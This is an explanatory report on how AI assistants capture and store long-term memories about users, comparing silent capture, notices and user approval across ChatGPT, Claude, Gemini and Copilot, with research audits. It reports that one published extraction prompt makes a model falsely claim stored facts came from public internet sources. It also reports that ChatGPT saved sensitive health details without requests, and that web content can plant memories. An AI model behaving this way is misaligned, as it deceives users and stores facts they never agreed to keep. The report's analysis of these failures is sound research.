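# Automatic memory capture and user-approved memory writes in AI assistants

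## How an assistant comes to remember something

AI assistants now keep notes about the people who use them. If someone mentions a new job or a dislike of long answers in one chat, an answer three weeks later can take it into account. Memory here means information stored outside the current conversation and supplied to the model in later ones. A memory write is any step that adds, changes or removes that information. Many assistants choose what to save on their own, and only some of those tell the user. Others save nothing until the user agrees. Who can block a write matters because a wrong entry can keep affecting answers long after the user has forgotten the remark behind it.

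### Why a model forgets

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, a large set of numbers, store what it learned in training. They don't change while people chat with it, so a chat leaves no trace in the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". A conversation seems continuous because the application sends the earlier messages again with each new one. Developers can store the transcript on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier messages as input on every turn. When the user opens a new chat, the application starts with an empty transcript, so the model has no record of earlier chats.

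Sending every old chat with each new request would soon exceed the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one request can use, including the model's answer. Long inputs cause problems even before the window is full. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, warns that most models perform poorly over long inputs, get distracted by stale or off-topic material, and respond more slowly and at higher cost.

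Changing a model's weights after each chat is difficult. Developers cannot update weights rapidly (Hu, Liu and colleagues, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, 2025), and it is hard to locate a fact such as a user's birthday in the weights or remove it (Du, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026). Most deployed agents therefore keep their notes in a store outside the model. Software copies some of the notes into the input of a new conversation, and the model processes them like any other text. Under the formal definition in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), memory affects behaviour only through this retrieved material.

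Storing memories as notes in plain words also lets a person read, correct or refuse them, which nobody can do with a small change to a billion model weights. Every design that asks for approval depends on people being able to do this.

### Memory, conversation and instructions

When the model answers, its input may contain the current conversation, instructions the user wrote, and memory, all as text. The conversation lasts only as long as the chat. LangChain calls it "short-term memory" and uses "long-term memory" for what carries over between chats. This report uses "memory" only for the long-term kind, as defined above.

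Instructions also carry over between chats, but they differ from memory in who writes them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the user writes the instruction files and the model writes the memory files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Claude Code loads material from both at the start of every conversation and treats it as context, which the model considers but may not follow. *Memorix* (2026) uses "memory" more broadly, counting rule files that people write as part of agent memory because they persist and the software injects them before the agent starts work. The narrower usage, which excludes such files, is better for discussing approval, because people who write an instruction themselves know that it exists and what it says.

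A request to remember something falls between automatic capture and a user-approved write. In OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a worked example of a travel-booking agent, the user types "Remember that I am vegetarian", and the model saves the note "Vegetarian (prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling)". The user supplied the fact and asked the model to save it, but the model chose the wording and added a qualification about travel.

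### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test", and the system proposes to remember "User is gluten intolerant". Five steps lead from the remark to its effect on a later answer.

1. Something is said or read. Here the user types a remark. The input could equally be a web page that the assistant opened or the output of a tool, which is how a planted memory begins: outside content, such as a page or a link, causes the assistant to store an entry.
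2. The system forms a candidate memory, a note that it proposes to keep and that has no effect yet. "User is gluten intolerant" has lost the two weeks and the test, and has gained a medical condition.
3. Someone or something decides. That may be a fixed rule, a model or the user.
4. The software stores the entry. It may also merge the entry with others or throw out an older one that conflicts with it.
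5. A later conversation loads the entry. In the spring the user asks for a birthday cake recipe, the input contains the line about gluten, and the recipe comes back with rice flour.

The error occurs at the second step, and the later steps only preserve it. The stored gluten entry is a false memory, meaning one that misstates what the user said or what is true. The user might turn out to be intolerant, but never said so.

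Several published designs include rules to prevent this kind of mistake. The admission rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, require that the user directly stated or explicitly confirmed the fact, and they state that the present tense alone never proves that something is lasting. Under that rule, the wording of "I'm avoiding gluten" would not be enough to show a lasting restriction. In *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, "I usually spend forty dollars" goes into the user's profile, while "Only sixty tonight" stays with the evening's shopping task. OpenAI's travel agent similarly separates notes for the current trip from notes for every trip.

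A fact that holds for two weeks fits awkwardly into such schemes, because it outlasts a session note but is far from a permanent trait. *Jarvis* gives each fact in its profile a validity period, so it could have stored "Avoiding gluten for a test" with an end date two weeks away.

Research pays less attention to validating new memories than to writing or retrieving them. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) say the software should first write a new record into quarantine, and a separate validation step should then promote it to live memory or reject it. They call validation "the missing gate". Of the 435 works they coded, 269 touch on retrieving memory, 200 on writing it and 87 on validating it, most of the 87 only implicitly. A user, a rule or a second model could do the validating.

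Provenance is the record of where a memory came from, whether the user, a document, a tool or the model's own inference. Du recommends ranking a user's statement above an agent's inference when the two conflict, which is only possible if the entry includes its source. The notes in OpenAI's travel example have a text, a date and some keywords, but no source field. This does little harm there because the example draws only on explicit user messages. However, when notes conflict, the example keeps the most recent one, so a mistaken "User is gluten intolerant" would replace a correct, older "Eats everything".

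The software can load memories in two ways. It may put a fixed portion of memory into every conversation, as OpenAI's example does with the six most recently updated long-term notes, or it may search the store and load only what seems relevant to the current message. With a fixed portion, the gluten entry is in the model's input even when the user wants help with a spreadsheet. With search, the entry is loaded when the conversation is about food, which is when it can mislead.

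### The update rule, and why one bad write lasts

Du writes the change in memory as an update rule. In its simplest form it is

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t))

Here M(t) is everything in memory at step t, and x(t) is the new input at that step, such as a message from the user. U is the whole procedure that turns the two into the next state of memory, including any merging and deleting. In words, what the assistant remembers next depends on what it remembers now and on what has just come in. Du's full version also gives U the model's own action a(t), feedback from the environment, and any reward signal. A companion rule describes how the model acts:

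a(t) = π(x(t), R(M(t), x(t)), g(t))

The function R retrieves memories relevant to the current input, g(t) represents the current goals, and π is the model. If saving requires approval, U depends on the user's answer. M(t+1) contains the candidate memory if the user confirms it and equals M(t) if the user declines.

Together, the rules explain why Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store". M(t) feeds into every action, so a wrong entry can affect every later answer until something removes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this propagation. M(t) and a(t) also feed back into U, so the wrong entry can help produce new entries, which the paper calls reproduction. With the gluten entry in place, the assistant recommends gluten-free bakeries, the user picks one, and the system notes "User shops at gluten-free bakeries". Deleting the gluten entry now leaves the bakery entry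 in memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same loop in a driving agent, which retrieves a flawed past record as an example, drives according to it, and stores the result as an example for next time.

*MemDoctor* (2026) tested how stored errors affect an agent's answers by planting wrong values in its memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still there. They raised the rate of failed answers by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the tainted record. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. The test covered 20 scenes and a single model, and because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, it does not measure how often assistants make them. The difference that other evidence made is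 still relevant to the gluten case, because an assistant that keeps only "User is gluten intolerant" and discards the sentence about the two-week test loses the evidence that could have corrected the record.

An answer can mention a false entry without relying on it, so *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) counts a response as wrong only if it states, assumes or directly relies on the complete error. Quoting the error to correct it does not count. The researchers also measure whether the model has come to assign a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one, since that shift may never show in the text the user sees.

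Checking the user's next message for problems does not address harm that, as Ding and colleagues put it, "already resides in durable state".

### Who decides, and when

Two design choices shape a memory write, and a designer can make them separately.

Designers must choose how far to involve the user in saving memories. An assistant may save only on request, when the user says "remember this". In automatic capture, the system decides what to save without being asked. Automatic capture is called silent capture if the user sees no sign of it at the time of the write. Capture with notice adds a message saying that the assistant has saved a memory, which is already in effect by then. With approval before saving, a candidate memory has no effect until the user confirms it. Approval prompts take up attention, and people who see many of them tend to start confirming them without reading, which is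 known as approval fatigue.

The other choice is when to save a memory. The system can write it during the chat, which LangChain calls writing "in the hot path". The entry is then available at once, and the assistant can tell the user about it, but working out what to save can delay the reply, and the model has to do it alongside its main task. The system can also write later, outside the conversation. The most ambitious form of this is background synthesis, in which a process reads many past chats and rewrites what is stored about the user. Background writing doesn't delay the reply, but someone has to decide how often to run it. LangChain notes that if it runs too seldom, other conversations go without the new information.

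The table follows the gluten remark through each degree of involvement, with the write happening during the chat.

| Degree of involvement | What the user sees | When "User is gluten intolerant" takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Save only on request | Nothing, since the remark was not a request | Never, unless the user asks the assistant to remember it |
| Silent capture | Nothing at the time; perhaps an odd recipe months later | As soon as the system writes it |
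| Capture with notice | A message such as "Memory saved: User is gluten intolerant" | Before the user reads the message |
| Approval before saving | A question such as "Remember that you are gluten intolerant?" | When the user confirms; never if the user declines |

An assistant can save a memory during a conversation or afterward, whether it does so silently, with a notice, with the user's approval, or at the user's request. A background process can send a notice the next morning or queue its proposals for the user to approve. A save on request can also finish later. For example, OpenAI's travel agent records "Remember that I am vegetarian" immediately and merges it into the long-term notes when the session ends.

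Timing affects how easily a user can judge an entry, though. If the assistant asks for approval during the chat, the sentence about the two-week test is still on the screen, and the user can easily see that the entry doesn't match it. A background process may base "User is gluten intolerant" on that sentence and two requests for gluten-free recipes from the same two weeks. A user who has to approve the entry a month later has no single sentence to check it against.

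## Automatic capture: how the system decides what to save

Under automatic capture, a model decides what to save, following the developer's instructions about what is worth keeping. It can store a fact such as "User is gluten intolerant" without asking the user. ChatGPT at first made these decisions only during conversations, but since 2025 it has also made them afterwards by reviewing old chats. Claude Code makes them while working on a programmer's code and saves the results to files on the programmer's machine.

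### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users in February 2024. The company told them in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or "let it pick up details itself". Either way, ChatGPT saved the entry to a list in the settings, where users could view and delete entries.

ChatGPT saves these details through a tool, a function outside the model that the model calls by writing a message in a fixed format. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, reconstructed the process from the chat logs of 80 users, who had obtained their own data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. For the gluten remark, a write would run like this:

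1. The user types "I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test."
2. The model judges that this may be useful later and sends the text of an entry to a tool named "bio", which can store, update or delete memories.
3. The tool answers "model set context updated", and the entry is now in the list.
4. The user sees the words "Memory updated" and can hover over them to reach the list. OpenAI added this notice in September 2024, after feedback from the test.

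The model is supposed to save what will be useful in later conversations. According to Dash and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's policy, it should keep preferences, recurring tasks and anything the user asks it to keep. It should leave out trivia, short-lived facts and sensitive data such as health information, unless the user requests them. The gluten remark falls under two of these exclusions, since it concerns health and expires in a fortnight. OpenAI trains the model to follow the exclusions, but it can still fail to do so. Dash and colleagues found health details among the stored entries.

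OpenAI and the researchers give different impressions of how often the model saves memories unprompted. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a newer system, says that saved memories "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. Yet Dash and colleagues, who searched the donated logs for words like "remember", "note that" and "save", found that only 84 of the 2,050 writes, or 4%, followed a request. The words they list are English and most of the participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed requests in Italian or German. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a later study of ChatGPT logs, used trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and accepted near matches. Still, requests could account for half of the writes only if the search missed more than nine in ten of them. Perhaps OpenAI also counts a plain statement such as "I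 own a coffee shop" as a strong cue, in which case the two accounts agree.

The writes were frequent, too. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything at all, it saved something at about every eleventh turn.

### Dreaming: a picture rewritten in the background

The model could write saved memories only during the conversation, so it lost anything it didn't note then. In April 2025 OpenAI added background synthesis, which it calls dreaming. The first version ran alongside the saved list, and OpenAI now says it was never sufficient on its own. Users could turn off the use of chat history, and OpenAI suggested that they ask ChatGPT if they wanted to know what it remembered.

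The rebuilt version began to reach paying users in the US on June 4, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). It has since spread to more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made the wider release practical.

OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists the sources for the rebuilt process as past chats, saved memories, instructions the user wrote, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Other people wrote some of that text. OpenAI says the process is meant to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and stay current, but its announcement gives no rules for what to include or leave out. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*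 describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, whereas the older system kept a list of single facts.

The new process differs mainly in how it handles time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, even though the user never reported coming home. If the process handles the gluten remark equally well, by April the profile will record that the user avoided gluten for two weeks in March for a test. But it could instead wrongly treat the recipe requests from those two weeks as a lasting habit.

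The user can review and correct the highlights of what the system remembers on a memory summary page. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions a notification when the process changes something, so the user has to check the page. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and a separate "Sources" label under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" for an item leaves the original chat in place. To remove a fact fully, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including the old chats. Otherwise the process can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same conversations, which is the reproduction problem from the update rule.

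Where the option is available, a user can switch back to the older list by choosing "Saved memories" in the settings, and return to the new system by choosing "Try improved memory". The older list is less detailed, but each line is a separate claim that a person can read and delete. OpenAI turns the new system off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated business workspaces, and warns customers there not to enter protected health information when using it.

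### Claude Code's notes to itself

Claude Code can read a project's files, so its memory has less to hold. Anthropic instructs it to save only what it cannot work out from the code. It keeps four kinds of notes:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences;
- corrections the user gives and approaches the user confirms;
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that neither the code nor its change history shows;
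- where to find information outside the project, such as an issue tracker.

Suppose a programmer tells the agent to install packages with pnpm, not npm. The agent judges whether remembering this would help in a future conversation. If so, it writes a small text file, labels it as feedback and adds a line to an index file called MEMORY.md. The programmer sees a message such as "Saved 2 memories". If the project's instruction file already contains the rule, the agent is supposed to save nothing.

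Anthropic has changed its view of what Claude Code should remember. When the feature came out, The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks* presented debugging as a main use, since users could solve a tricky problem once and never have to explain the fix again. Anthropic now says the agent skips debugging fixes because it can derive them from the code.

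At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever is shorter. The agent opens individual notes only when it needs them. If a new entry pushes the index over the limit, the software saves it but returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file. Anything past the limit won't be loaded at the next start, so a correct note can be on disk without influencing the conversation.

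The feature is on by default in sessions on the user's own computer. Before it existed, programmers had to write these notes themselves. Notes take effect without approval, but the programmer can open the files with the /memory command and edit or delete them. These are the same files the model reads, whereas ChatGPT users check a summary of the memory.

### Extract, then reconcile

Companies rarely publish the instructions behind their products' memory, but researchers do publish theirs. Many open systems use one model call to extract facts from a conversation and a second to compare each fact with what is already stored. Mem0, a memory system that researchers often use for comparison, works this way, and *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces the prompt for its second call. For each new fact, the model must add it, update an existing entry, delete an existing entry, or change nothing.

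With the gluten remark, and a store that already contains "Eats everything", the procedure runs as follows.

In the extraction step, the model reads the conversation and lists facts, such as "User is gluten intolerant". The extraction prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) calls for concise statements that make sense without the original context, and includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". This warning pushes the model towards saving too much.

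**Lookup.** The software finds stored entries that resemble the new material. *Cognis* (2026) fetches the ten most similar by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The stored entry "Eats everything" should be among them. Without this step, the model would treat each extraction separately and fill the store with duplicates and contradictions.

**Decision.** The model chooses an operation. Here the published designs part ways, and the older entry survives under some of them only.

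| Design | Rule for a conflict | What happens to "Eats everything" |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-R1* (2025) | Delete an entry that the new fact contradicts | The model deletes it |
| LightMem, whose prompt *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces | The more recent entry wins | The model deletes it in a later offline pass |
| *Cognis* | Update what the new fact supersedes and link the versions; delete what it explicitly contradicts | The model replaces or deletes it; after a replacement, a link leads back to it |
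| *Memory-R2* (2026) | Delete only what the new fact proves false, not what is merely outdated | It stays if the model judges it outdated |
| *MemGuard* (2026) | When in doubt between adding and updating, add | It probably stays, beside the new entry |

If the candidate is true, deleting the old entry keeps the assistant from holding two entries that disagree. If the candidate is false, as it is here, deletion removes the kind of contrary record that limited the harm in *MemDoctor*'s test. A designer who expects many extraction errors has reason to prefer the cautious rules.

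Reconciliation also does little to correct the original mistake. Mem0's second prompt compares extracted facts with stored entries, so it can't recover the two weeks and the test if the extraction step has already dropped them. *Cognis* gives the model the new messages together with the old entries, so the user's own words are still available. These details also fit in a short entry. *Memory-R2* limits each entry to 20 words, and "User is avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test" takes ten.

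One extraction prompt in *Auto-Dreamer* limits the model to facts from the conversation, but requires it to answer "found from publicly available sources on internet" if anyone asks where the information came from. A user who asked why the assistant thinks they are gluten intolerant would therefore get a false answer.

Even an accurate entry can become outdated, because the procedure runs only when a new fact arrives. If the user finishes the test, goes back to ordinary bread and never mentions it, the procedure has no new fact to compare, and the store still contains "User is avoiding gluten" in the summer.

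### The case for letting the system decide

Stale entries are one of the better arguments for automation, and OpenAI relies on it heavily. Its example is a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore and has since flown home to California. When the user asks for take-out that's still open tonight, the assistant with the stale note says that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery there. The assistant with the revised memory suggests places near the user's home. Someone who keeps a list by hand can fix such an entry, but has to remember that it exists, and usually learns of it from a bad answer.

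Another argument is that people rarely save things themselves. To save a fact manually in Google's Gemini, the user opens the settings, finds the personal context page, clicks "Add", types the fact and submits it, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The user can also ask in the chat. Either way, they have to interrupt what they are doing and think about future conversations. In the logs that Dash and colleagues studied, only 25 of the 80 participants ever asked ChatGPT to remember anything. But ChatGPT was also saving things automatically, so participants might have asked more often if asking had been the only way to save something.

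People also can't foresee which facts will matter. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, the assistant gives a long shopping checklist and leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, it already has details of the user's camera, housing and flashes from earlier chats, so it names one part that fits and warns that it won't work with the second pair of flashes. Few people would think to save the model number of a camera housing. Living near San Francisco should shape every restaurant recommendation, but it feels too obvious to write down.

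These are good arguments, but they support different things. People rarely save memories by hand and can't predict what will be useful, which is a reason for the system to notice facts and propose them. A system that asks for approval can do that too. Staleness is closer to an argument for automatic writing, because keeping a profile current takes many small edits and nobody wants to confirm each one. Changing "is going" to "went" after the date has passed also adds little that the user hasn't already told the assistant. But "User is gluten intolerant" is a new claim about a person, and the convenience of revising old entries automatically doesn't justify saving it without asking.

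### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published its own test scores for three versions of ChatGPT's memory: saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025), and the rebuilt dreaming (2026). One test checks whether the assistant recalls a fact the user gave earlier, such as their camera setup. Another checks whether it respects a preference, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third uses questions whose correct answers change over time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the 2025 and 2026 scores, and The Decoder adds two from 2024.

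| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Accuracy over time has improved the most since 2025, by about 23 points, which fits the claim that background revision helps with stale entries. The rebuilt system still fails about a quarter of the questions that test this.

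OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. It described the kinds of questions in its announcement but not how many it used, and it did not state whether the same model wrote the answers in all three years. If a better model answered in 2026, some of the gain may not be due to memory. The recall test also measures whether the assistant uses a relevant fact correctly, so a system that stored more false entries could still score higher if it also stored more true ones.

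Every version in the comparison saves memories automatically, without asking users to confirm each one first. The figures are evidence that OpenAI's automatic memory has improved, but they don't show how much of that improvement an assistant would lose by asking.

### Defaults in Claude, Gemini and Copilot

In October 2025, users of Anthropic's chat app had to turn memory on, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) reported. Memory is now on by default on personal plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Business customers' defaults depend mostly on when they created their organisation. The app used to summarise chats afterwards, but since August 2026 it has saved topics during the conversation. OpenAI moved away from saving memories during conversations that same summer. Anthropic made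 the change so that new information is available sooner. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, for example, the next conversation can use the new date.

By default, Claude's memory leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as its example of something a user might choose to include.

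Google turns on Gemini's memory of past chats by default, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. This memory depends on a separate setting that keeps the user's chats, and Google also turns on that setting by default for adults.

Microsoft's Copilot is harder to classify. Microsoft says saving is on by default for people who sign in with a Microsoft 365 account, but that Copilot asks whether to save information that seems important. In an older help page, from February 2026, Microsoft said Copilot saves key information automatically. For personal accounts, Microsoft said personalization was on by default wherever it was available, but that page predates the app's August 2026 update. On the updated app's privacy page, Microsoft explains how to turn saved memories off but doesn't state the default.

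| Assistant | Default | What happens to the gluten remark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans | On, saves during the chat | Claude should not save it unless the user has turned on sensitive topics |
| Gemini | On, if the user's chats are kept | Gemini may use it; Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* gives lactose intolerance as an example |
| Copilot, Microsoft 365 account | On, but Copilot asks about what seems important | Copilot may ask whether to save it |
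| Copilot, personal account | On where available, before the August 2026 update | Copilot should not save it, because Microsoft excludes sensitive data |

"On by default" thus covers both an assistant that writes without asking and one that is ready to ask.

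## What automatic capture has been found to save

Companies publish rules for what their assistants should remember, but not the memories themselves, so researchers have to ask users for their records to see what an assistant keeps. Two audits of ChatGPT have done this. Dash and colleagues studied users mostly in Europe and the United States, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In both audits, more than 95% of the memory writes followed no request that the researchers could detect.

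### Two audits of donated histories

Both teams recruited participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks, and the participants donated exports of their ChatGPT histories. Dash and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The larger audit collected histories up to February 2026 and excluded anyone who had sent ten or fewer messages.

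| | Dash and colleagues | *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 1,057 |
| Users with any memory write | 65 | 766 |
| Memory writes | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Writes after a detected request | 4% | 4.64% |
| What the researchers looked for | Personal data, psychological detail, support in the user's own words | Health information |

The 7,051 writes in the larger audit came from about one conversation in 25, so most chats left nothing behind.

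Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each entry by categories from the GDPR. The model marked 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the law's term for especially sensitive kinds such as health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Of the participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had one about health. These figures are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time.

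The 28% figure probably understates the share of entries that are personal data under the GDPR, which defines the term in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The researchers told the model to look for details such as names, addresses and facts about someone's economic or social identity, and to ignore general facts such as a language preference. But a language preference stored in a named person's account also relates to an identifiable person, so most entries about a user would count.

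The 7% figure is better evidence of how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's policy, which allows sensitive entries only when the user asks for them. Seven percent of 2,050 is roughly 140 entries, but only 84 writes of any kind followed a detected request. Even if all 84 were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without a detected request.

Dash and colleagues also report psychological information in 52% of entries, though most of it is less intimate than that term suggests. The largest category, "desires", appears in 73% of those entries and includes ordinary preferences and goals, so a wish for shorter answers would count. Emotions, as in the entry that begins "User has been feeling lonely at times", appear in 14%.

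### Health details in the larger audit

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used an open model, Llama 3.3, to look for health information without sending donated chats to an outside company. The model labelled 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries as health disclosures, which suggests that ChatGPT picks out health details when it writes memories.

The rest of the audit's numbers don't support this. Of the 2,899 entries with a health label, 1,805 got it because they included an age, gender or occupation, which the researchers count as context for a medical question. The same model also gave every entry a risk score from 1 to 5, where 1 means no personal health data. It scored 5,760 entries as 1 and only 1,291 (18%) higher, so at least 1,600 entries had both a health label and a score of 1. The 18% is slightly below the share of conversations that contained health information.

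The two highest risk scores, for things like named hospitals, patient numbers and stigmatised conditions, went to 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memories. The model was instructed to assume that any symptom a person mentions is their own unless they state otherwise, which may have inflated both sets of counts. A parent who asked how to treat a rash, without saying it was their child's, would be counted as disclosing their own condition.

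The researchers' most worrying claim is that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. One of their examples is "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". If the user had a bad cold, that entry would be wrong within a fortnight but might still be stored when they next asked about tiredness. The researchers don't report how often this happens. They had a model alter details in their examples to protect privacy, and they don't print the user's message beside each memory, so readers can't tell whether "persistent" was the user's word or ChatGPT's. Symptoms were the main subject of 125 memory entries, under 2% of the total, compared with about 3.4% of conversations. On these figures, ChatGPT keeps symptoms less often than people mention them.

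### Unrequested and unwanted

The evidence that 96% of the entries were unrequested doesn't show that users didn't want them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* comes close to treating them as unwanted when it describes them as extracted without prompts or consent.

Both audits detected requests by trigger words such as "remember", but people also tell an assistant things without such words, hoping it will take them into account. Dash and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user types "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves "User prefers work-life balance". That memory counts as unrequested, though someone who states a preference would often be annoyed to have to repeat it.

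Neither team asked participants whether they wanted the entries. The larger audit's survey covered age, gender and country, and the other team worked from the logs. Users who never deleted an entry may have liked it or never seen it, so the absence of a complaint isn't evidence of approval. When the larger audit's researchers tried ChatGPT themselves, the "memory updated" notice did not appear every time it saved a memory.

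In the larger audit, 291 of the 1,057 users had no memory entries, and the researchers suspect that some had turned memory off. If people who dislike automatic memory tend to turn it off, the users whose entries the audits counted are more likely to tolerate it.

It is more reasonable to infer that users did not want a memory saved because they did not request it when the memory contains sensitive facts, since OpenAI's policy treats an explicit request as the sign that a user wants such facts stored. For other memories, the audits show who decided to save them, but not how users felt about it.

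Both audits also describe the older saved-memories tool, and neither measures what the rebuilt system stores. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* opens with a quotation from OpenAI's announcement of dreaming and refers throughout to "background memory synthesis", but its data stop in February 2026, four months before that system came out. Repeating the audits may be difficult because both depended on ChatGPT's data export, which the researchers believe no longer includes memory entries.

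### Four ways to get a remark wrong

None of this shows whether the entries are correct. The earlier remark, "I'm avoiding gluten for two weeks for a test," illustrates the few kinds of error that occur at capture.

| Error | Possible entry | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard | "User has an exam in two weeks" | The system misunderstood "test" |
| Over-general | "User follows a restrictive diet" | The user mentioned only gluten |
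| Temporary made permanent | "User avoids gluten" | The two weeks are missing |
| Inferred and never said | "User has coeliac disease" | The user gave no diagnosis |

"User is gluten intolerant" combines the last two.

Automatic capture can save the opposite of what a user said. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of memory systems, gives the example of a user who says that a new fascination with parrots made them reconsider their earlier dislike. The system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another example, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies by mentioning Linda and Joseph, but the system saves Mark, taking the false entry from the assistant's own words.

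Over-generalising can be dangerous when it removes a condition. *MemGuard* describes a conversation which mentions that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, and that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better. A system that stores "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches" turns one friend's experience into a general rule and omits the warning about asthma.

Automatic capture can turn one offhand comment into a lasting description of the user. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five inexpensive models chat about everyday tasks, such as organising a garage, with a user who mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Each model then wrote notes for future conversations. Four of the five recorded the remark in at least 99% of runs, and the fifth, Claude Haiku 5.5, did so in 78%. Without the remark, such a note appeared in at most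 5% of runs. GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily".

Cahyono also checked whether these notes made later answers worse by counting how often the answers left out information critical to a decision. Four of the five models left out such information more often than when memory held only the facts of the scenario. Compared with the same earlier chat without the remark, however, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 8 percentage points. The test also forced each model to write notes after every session, while a real assistant might have saved nothing, so it is better evidence of what models write when they save something than of how often this happens in products.

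*MemGuard* also counts it as a capture error when the system never saves a relevant fact or fails to update an old entry after the user supplies newer information.

### How often systems get it wrong

HaluMem measures capture directly, while most earlier tests checked only the assistant's final answers. Chen and colleagues invented 20 users and used language models to script 10 to 20 years of each one's life as conversations with an assistant, about 30,000 exchanges in all. They also planted traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't respond. They knew in advance which facts a good memory system should save, and after each session they compared these with what the system had stored.

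| System | Expected facts it saved | Accuracy of its entries | False assistant claims it ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43% | 62% | 56% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% |

Nearly two-fifths of what even the best system saved was wrong by this measure. Most of the systems that were good at ignoring false claims saved little of anything. This pattern became extreme in a second version of the test, which padded the conversations with irrelevant material to about a million tokens per user. In that version, Mem0 ignored 88% of the false claims but saved only 3% of the facts it should have, and accuracy ranged from 26% to 46%.

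The errors were concentrated in entries that did not match anything Mem0 was supposed to save. In the shorter version of the test, Mem0 wrote 16,291 entries, of which 10,556 matched, and 86% of those were accurate. Since overall accuracy was 61%, the other 5,735 must have been about 14% accurate. Mem0 also saved something in more than half of exchanges, whereas ChatGPT, in the logs of Dash and colleagues, saved at about every eleventh turn, counting only conversations where it saved anything. A system designed to miss nothing ends up storing a lot of unneeded and often wrong material.

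These rates can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT or Claude, because the users were invented, the conversations contained deliberate traps, and GPT-4o did the scoring. Some of the researchers also worked on MemOS, one of the systems they tested. High error rates are not inevitable with automatic capture, since some designs do better. *MemGuard* stores stable facts, one-off events and rules of behaviour separately, and its developers report 89.5% on HaluMem's measure of accuracy. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces wrong answers back to the step that caused them, found very few capture errors in EverMemOS, another memory system.

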